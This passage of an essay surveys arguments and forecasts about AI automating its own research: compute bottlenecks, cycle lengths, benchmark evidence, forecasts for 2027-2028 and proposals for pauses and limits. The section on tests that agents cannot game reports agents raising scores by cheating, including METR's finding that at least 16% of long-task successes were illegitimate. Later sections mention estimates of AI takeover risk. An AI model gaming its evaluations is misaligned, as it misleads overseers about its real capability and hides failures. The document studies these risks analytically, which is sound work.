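where both inputs equal 1 today. With computing fixed at 1, ten times as much labour gives 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8. However much labour a company adds, the total never exceeds 2. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
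|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26x | 1.26x | 1.26x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No limit |

If the elasticity is 0.5, full automation would cause at most a brief burst of progress, because research input could double only once before the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slowed progress down again. For an elasticity of 0.83, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. It also quotes Epoch AI as saying that nobody has a good estimate of the true value.

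Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can substitute for computing in AI research. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a lack of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion. When they allowed for experiments that have to grow along with the largest models, the elasticity of substitution fell to about zero, which means extra labour is useless without extra chips. A paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive.

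The disagreement therefore depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better software keeps reducing the compute their experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this reply, noting that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. But the reply fails if experiments must be nearly as large as the next frontier model. Better software would let the company train a more powerful model on the same chips, but the experiments would have to grow to match, so the company could run no more of them than before.

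Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI agents might find better ways to do so, so Chan and colleagues think the question is still open. The weak-to-strong method failed to improve Claude Sonnet 4, which is a reason for caution, though it was only one attempt. Spending patterns also suggest that experiments are hard to replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. But labour was expensive then, so this doesn't show what a company would do with millions of cheap AI researchers.

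A company may also need more chips to benefit from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements, including the Transformer, helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version, an improvement is useless until a company has enough computing power. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might then discover excellent algorithms that their company could not yet use.

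Companies keep buying chips, and total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. A chip shortage would therefore probably not stop progress, but it could limit how fast progress becomes.

A company could, in principle, measure the crucial number by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing and comparing their results. As a much cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

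### How short a cycle can get

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to finish training and testing a model before that model can do research. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. In the calculation that gave a tenfold acceleration in 17 months, each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. To keep up, AI researchers would have to shorten training drastically or improve existing models through post-training and better scaffolds.

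Ord argues that the length of this cycle deserves much more attention. Taken literally, the growth model with λ = 1.2 fits infinitely many doublings into 7.7 years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this, and proves that it can't happen unless the time per cycle shrinks towards zero. If a cycle takes at least three months and each one doubles A, A can't grow more than 16-fold a year. Growth at that limit would still be extraordinarily fast, but it would be steady exponential growth.

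Ord therefore expects progress in any explosion to speed up as AI replaces slow human work, level off at a fast but steady rate when the cycle can't get any shorter, and then slow as the technology approaches some limit. Rewriting a scaffold can take seconds, but Ord doubts that such quick changes can achieve much without changes to the model itself.

### Whether agents can do enough of the work

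Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay, accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but argues that friction will weaken every part of the self-improvement loop. Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's prediction error, but that doesn't necessarily make the model more useful to people. In his view, more than 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance without damaging other abilities.

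Athanor, run later in the year, partly supports him. Its agents improved six skills at once rather than just raising a single number, but most of the money went on the last six points.

Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of huge numbers of agents. A researcher may benefit from three or four, but few could direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Handing the planning to another model might not help, because similar models tend to have similar ideas. Both points support a low λ in the growth model. The agents in the weak-to-strong study did converge on similar ideas, but people fixed this easily, so convergence may not be a serious barrier.

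His other objection is that people will still compete for computing power and are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of it to an unsupervised system. This seems right for now. It could change if agents repeatedly made better choices than managers, because a company that kept overruling the agents would fall behind.

Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but whether it does will depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. To test Lambert's prediction, people would first have to agree on how to measure AI progress.

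In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, is more optimistic about automation but expects it to reach routine work before original ideas. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for efficiency gains within the current approach and 200 look for new approaches. Agents can do much of the coding and testing for both groups. But as of February 2026, he thought they often failed completely at producing interesting hypotheses and research agendas.

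Ball also answers this objection, saying that a brilliant researcher could direct many automated junior researchers. But the supply of brilliant people would still limit progress, so the laboratory's output would not keep accelerating unless AI also took over coming up with ideas.

Ball's guesses about routine work vary widely. With ten times as many researchers, yearly efficiency gains of 400% might rise to 4,000%, which he considers unlikely. They might instead only double, or rise by a fifth. If all three guesses assume a tenfold increase in researchers, they imply λ values of 1, 0.3 and 0.08. If λ were 0.3, progress would speed up only if β were even lower, which would mean ideas barely got harder to find.

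*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why more agents can't always make up for missing abilities. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, while more capable software reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. By Amdahl's law, if people must still do a tenth of the work, even unlimited AI labour makes research at most ten times faster. Cutting the human share to a twentieth would double that limit.

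Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might cause a growth spurt that then fades. For instance, if the code that controls the chips already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Agents may be especially good at this kind of optimisation because they can check the results easily. A company's progress could speed up rapidly while its agents worked through such problems, then slow down once the remaining ones needed new designs.

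### A test that agents can't game

If the test used to judge new versions is flawed, a system may raise its score without becoming more capable, as some agents did in the weak-to-strong study.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) offers a way to estimate how strongly faster research would feed on itself. It uses a reproduction number, similar to the one used for epidemics, that compares how strongly improvements feed back into research with how quickly research gets harder. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. The number also depends on how much of each improvement survives testing and ends up in the next model.

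Suppose the number would be 1.5 if every improvement were real. If a third of the apparent gains came from gaming the tests, it would fall to 1, and progress would stop feeding on itself. METR found that at least 16% of successes on its longest tasks were illegitimate. If the same share of the gains were false, the number would still be 1.26, so moderate cheating would weaken the feedback loop without stopping it. But if more capable agents were also better at cheating, the share of false gains could grow with every cycle.

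People can make cheating harder by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often. AI research also has some natural checks, since researchers can test whether a new training method produces a model that does better on fresh problems. Ord is more worried about fields without a clear way to rate answers, where performance might level off even with unlimited computing power.

Faster research that feeds on itself could lead to an explosion in some abilities but not others. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the feedback needs only the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms. Models could become vastly better at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. They add that these gains might spread to other abilities, for example if AI researchers discovered a way for models to learn new skills from very little data.

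### When companies learn from each other

Most of these arguments are about a single company in isolation, but companies learn from each other through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Burtsev extends the model to several organisations and finds that progress across the network can feed on itself even if it would fade in each organisation on its own.

In a hypothetical case with two companies, each improvement at one leads to another 0.7 times as large at the same company in the next cycle. If the companies share improvements, it also leads to one 0.4 times as large at the rival. Without sharing, a gain of 10 units leads to 7, then 4.9, and soon fades. With sharing, it leads to 7 units at the first company and 4 at the second, a total of 11, and the total rises to 12.1 in the following cycle. The reproduction number is below 1 for each company alone but 1.1 for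 the two together.

Burtsev also simulates networks of three organisations. An open network, where each organisation learns a lot from the others, takes 2.8 years to get from one capability milestone to a higher one. A closed network takes 6.1 years, even though the open network has 20% less research effort. Burtsev chose the milestones and the strength of sharing for illustration, so the results show that an open network could progress faster with less effort, but not that this is likely.

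The model probably overstates the effect if companies tend to make the same discoveries, because learning a rival's method helps a company little if it would have found the method itself a month later. Commercial secrecy also limits sharing. But ideas clearly spread. Athanor's agents, for instance, learned from public data produced by other developers using stronger models, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months.

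This kind of acceleration would be hard to detect. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a cycle of half a year, an extra gain would take at least 3.6 years to double, however much effort the companies put in. To detect it, auditors would have to measure how much each company's research benefits from its own models and from its rivals' work, over several generations. An auditor who examined only one company could correctly conclude that its progress was not feeding on itself and still miss an acceleration across the industry.

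## Forecasts of when AI could build its successor, and what they assume

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Some now think AI will probably take over AI research in 2027, while at least one still expects full automation around 2040. Their dates differ partly because they are predicting different events. For example, an AI that can run a laboratory's research may still be worse at medicine than a good doctor.

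### Who is predicting what

In *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 newsletter issue, Clark forecasts that a frontier model will be able to train the next version of itself without human help, which is the forecast event closest to an AI building its successor.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a slightly different milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This compares AIs alone with people alone, so people might still add something useful after a company passes the milestone. The group also forecasts when AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks.

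Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, worries about a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He gave odds on one in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

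| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model can train its successor alone | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Most AI progress is engineering, which AI can already largely do |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | METR's estimate is about right and the trend continues |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Skill at AI research soon leads to every other skill |
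| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Nobody slows down |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 | Progress in checkable fields carries over to AI research |

Christiano's one-in-three figure is about what AI will be able to do. He puts the chance that AI actually takes over next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

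Several other forecasters are more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

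### How Clark and the AI Futures Project get their dates

Clark relies on public evidence, mostly benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published paper, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the top score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in about 16 months. He concludes that AI can now automate much or even all of AI engineering, and that most progress comes from engineering.

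Clark doesn't predict 2027 because he thinks AI research also needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way when he wrote. Given his two figures, if 2027 passes without such a model, the chance of one in 2028 is about 43% (30 of the remaining 70 percentage points). If none has arrived by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

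METR estimates that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This assumes that Anthropic's pace has doubled and would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI. Lifland and colleagues use that figure and other recent data to estimate in six ways when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
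| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson in which better software speeds up its own improvement | 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

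The dates agree quite well, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods depend on the same few months of data from one company. If Anthropic made a single big leap with Mythos, or METR overestimated the acceleration, several of these dates would move later together. But most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late if automating research does speed it up.

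The February 2027 date is the most fragile. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. A surprise that large could mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if AI's contribution were that large, and 15% of the time if it were smaller. The report would then raise the probability from 4% to only 14%. Lifland and colleagues suspect the model rather than the measurement, and examine its possible faults without reaching strong conclusions. That is reasonable, but if the model was badly wrong in August, its 2027 date doesn't deserve much trust either.

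The predicted dates also depend on how the speed-up changed over time. They moved later when the group required its model to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May as well as 1.7-fold in November.

### How the choice of curve changes the date

Anthropic's automation index put the share of AI research and development led by AI at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. These few months of data do little to settle when AI would lead 90% of the work, because many curves fit both points and give very different dates.

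| Curve through the two points | When AI would lead 90% of the work |
|---|---|
| Exponential: the share nearly doubles every month | October 2026 |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | Around the start of January 2027 |
| Straight line: five percentage points a month | September 2027 |
| S-curve that levels off at 60% | Never |

The exponential can't continue for long, because it passes 100% within days of reaching 90%. An S-curve suits a percentage better, but the forecaster has to assume where it levels off. Early data provide almost no evidence of that level, because a curve that levels off at 60% looks much like one that levels off at 100% until it starts to flatten.

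Small errors in the ratings also change the forecast. If Claude's rating for August was six points too high and the true figure was 20%, the straight line reaches 90% in February 2028. If the rating was six points too low and the true figure was 32%, the line reaches 90% in May 2027, nine months earlier.

Even a perfect extrapolation of this share would not give a date for an AI that builds its successor. People still supervise work at AL4, and the index classed no work as AL5 in August, so that level has no trend to extend. To get a late-2027 date from the automation levels, Lifland and colleagues therefore also have to judge which mix of levels amounts to a superhuman AI researcher.

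Extrapolating the pace of progress has the same problem. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher is four years away at the old pace. At twice that pace, it would take two years. It would take about 37 months at 1.3 times the old pace and 16 months at 3 times, and METR would not have found either pace surprising. If the pace has now doubled and doubles again every six months, it would take less than a year. Cotra makes this sort of assumption explicit, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

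### Whether OpenAI got its research intern

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that "we think it is plausible" the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Information described the same dates as a specific prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

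OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had met the first deadline. It probably had by its own definition, which includes no required success rate or limit on how much help the system may need.

In November, Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the software that runs a finished model. A human intern with that record would be useful for some tasks and need a lot of supervision on others. OpenAI's definition allows for that, so meeting the deadline is evidence of real progress but not of much independence.

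OpenAI could also meet its March 2028 target without a system that builds its successor alone. The company describes its goal as an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" and enables iterative improvements, so people could still choose the research directions and decide which models to train.

### The case for slower change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they doubt forecasts of sudden transformation for two reasons. First, they argue that most tests of recursive self-improvement use tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. Second, they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes more than AI's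 abilities will.

The argument about organisations concerns deployment. In medicine, for example, Kapoor and colleagues say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask whether institutions could make trials faster and more efficient. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the broader position in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

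This is a good reason to expect slow adoption of agents at hospitals and banks, but a weak one for AI companies. An AI company can give an agent to its own researchers without waiting for a regulator or persuading a customer. OpenAI's median researcher went from modest to heavy use of agents in about eight months. AI companies do have some organisational bottlenecks. Anthropic has a backlog of code to review, and it reports that its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. But it has strong reasons to fix such problems quickly, and its staff can build the software needed to fix them.

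The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, by contrast, is directly relevant to research inside AI companies. Kapoor helped run the experiment in which human experts rejected two papers by AI agents, and Owen and Bye found a similar weakness when they asked agents to invent a training technique. A newer benchmark provides similar evidence. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers, on subjects from choosing training data to designing model architectures. Each task has a working baseline and a best possible score, and an agent's grade is the share of the gap between the two that it closes on a hidden test. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

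Those percentages may make agents look further behind people than they are. The best possible score can be 100% accuracy or zero error, and a skilled researcher might not get close to that either. Comparing agents with people who had the same time and computing power would be much more informative. The low pretraining scores still matter, because an AI that builds its successor from scratch has to do pretraining well.

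One experiment with two papers also can't show whether the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly, but an agent's papers could improve a lot before an expert would accept one, so repeated rejections could hide progress.

Forecasters disagree mainly about whether skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other tasks. Patel thinks AI's rapid progress in fields such as mathematics shows what is about to happen to AI research. Clark was more hesitant in May, noting that mathematics and computer science might be unusually suited to AI. Experiments on small models have clear scores, much as a mathematical proof can be checked, but there is no such test for a decision about what the next frontier model should be good at. If companies can break most of their research into problems with clear scores, the gap that worries Kapoor and colleagues will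 matter less.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts more of the evidence for fast AI research but questions what it implies. METR's report covers the automation of AI research at Anthropic. It doesn't show that an AI that excels at AI research will soon beat top experts at everything else, which might require data from many other fields. This seriously weakens the claim that AI may beat top experts before 2028, but not the claim that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI's contribution is smaller than 1.7-fold and both dates should be later.

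### Interviews with researchers and Anthropic's three scenarios

For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers at leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees broadly agreed that agents would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers of AI, but disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers may know more about what agents can do, or they may be more inclined to believe in their employers' plans. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, and they predate the agents of 2026.

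Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, the agents customers can buy will become a poorer guide to what AI can do in research.

The Anthropic Institute describes three scenarios instead of giving dates:

- Progress stalls, while today's models spread through the economy. This could happen because research judgement doesn't improve with more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short.
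- AI does most of the development work and efficiency gains compound, but people still set the directions and judge the results.
- AI systems build their own successors, and the supply of computing power largely determines the pace. People mostly oversee and verify the work.

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic considered a stall unlikely because none of the capabilities it measured had begun to level off. It thought the world was probably heading into the scenario where people keep setting directions. Clark, who co-wrote the essay, had given 60% odds a month earlier on a model that can train its successor by the end of 2028. The two views are compatible if a period of human-led automation comes first and lasts only a couple of years.

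### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Even at Anthropic, AI wrote just over 80% of the merged code in May 2026. The company reported more than 90% for September 2026, a year after the end of his three-to-six-month range. Its leaders had claimed 90% earlier, but they used a broader count. Amodei foresaw a change that many programmers doubted, but he was about a year too early even on the most favourable test.

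Expectations of rapid progress in 2025 were also too optimistic. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August of that year, but they did not. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, which was not dramatically faster than the 185 days of 2024. By METR's later estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months late.

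Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI taking over AI research. When they wrote it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. On METR's figures, the speed-up from AI is now about five months ahead of that scenario.

The same group moved its dates earlier during 2026, but too slowly to anticipate METR's findings. It had been forecasting the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead brought their dates forward only slightly in *Q2.5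 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also explained that time horizons were a poor basis for such forecasts, because nobody knew what horizon, if any, would be enough for an AI to replace a software engineer. Less than three months later, METR's report led them to expect a harder milestone in 2027.

Patel's view changed just as fast. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks many of these revisions come from people catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. If so, the new dates may be better than the old ones. Even so, a forecast that moves by years after one report is evidently very uncertain.

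Clark expected a small-scale demonstration of a model training its successor within a year or two, and that forecast is holding up so far. In spring 2026, agents that post-trained small models got only about half the improvement that human experts did. By the autumn, Athanor's agents had post-trained a four-billion-weight model to match Alibaba's own general-purpose version. The agents did only the post-training, but this is a step towards the demonstration Clark expected.

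These cases are too few to produce a reliable correction, but they suggest that forecasters are often off by six months to a year even when they are right about the direction. With an error of that size, something predicted for 2027 could easily happen in 2028.

### What forecasters stand to gain

Many of these forecasters benefit if others believe them. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may pay more for a company if they believe its product will soon improve itself. Salvaggio also stresses Anthropic's redactions and METR's close ties to the industry it monitors.

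These are reasons to check the claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false. Anthropic also made some of them in securities filings, where misleading investors can have legal consequences. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, but he wants AI companies to stop some of their most valuable research, which doesn't promote their products. Clark co-founded Anthropic and has an obvious interest in its success, but he based his forecast on benchmarks that anyone can examine.

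Forecasters outside the companies also have interests at stake. The AI Futures Project is best known for a scenario named after 2027, so an intelligence explosion that year would greatly improve its reputation. Kapoor and colleagues set out their views in a post announcing a new research organisation devoted to the bottlenecks they describe. A sensible response is to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check, and less to claims when the company that benefits from them controls the data.

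### If developers keep people in the loop

Nearly all of these forecasts assume that developers will let AI take over the research as soon as it can. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano attaches the same condition to his one-in-three chance. Both want a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, while Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence midway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies would have to keep going even if their models were going wrong. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster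 if companies go as fast as they can.

Clark urges caution because safety failures can accumulate when each model builds the next. If a method for keeping AI safe works 99.9% of the time, the chance that it has worked every time falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. Like the calculation for an agent's errors over a long task, this one assumes that nobody detects and repairs a failure. Keeping people involved is one way to catch and fix failures, as long as they can still understand what they are checking.

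OpenAI wrote in September that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement by systems that reliably do what people intend. It wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards RSI. Early in November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated research. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

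Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would be hard to verify because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips have many other uses. A company that secretly continued could take the lead. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who leads. The offer therefore requires little of Anthropic until someone builds a system for checking compliance, which the company has promised to help with.

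On November 30, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He said that using it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at a job without making it much better at predicting text.

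OpenAI's experience supports Kaplan's worry about narrow limits. When the company restricted work on its Astra model in August, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. Limiting one model or one measurement may redirect research more than slow it.

Companies could also choose a milder measure than a pause, such as letting agents do nearly all the research but requiring a person to choose the goals, control the tests and approve each new model. The agents would then have limits because people decided to impose them, as is true of many commercial agents. Competition would make such a rule hard to keep if it slowed a company down much.

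A deliberate slowdown would also make the forecasts harder to judge. If no model can build its own successor by the end of 2028, Clark would take that as evidence of a fundamental flaw in current AI. But it would not be evidence of a flaw if companies had agreed not to build such a model.
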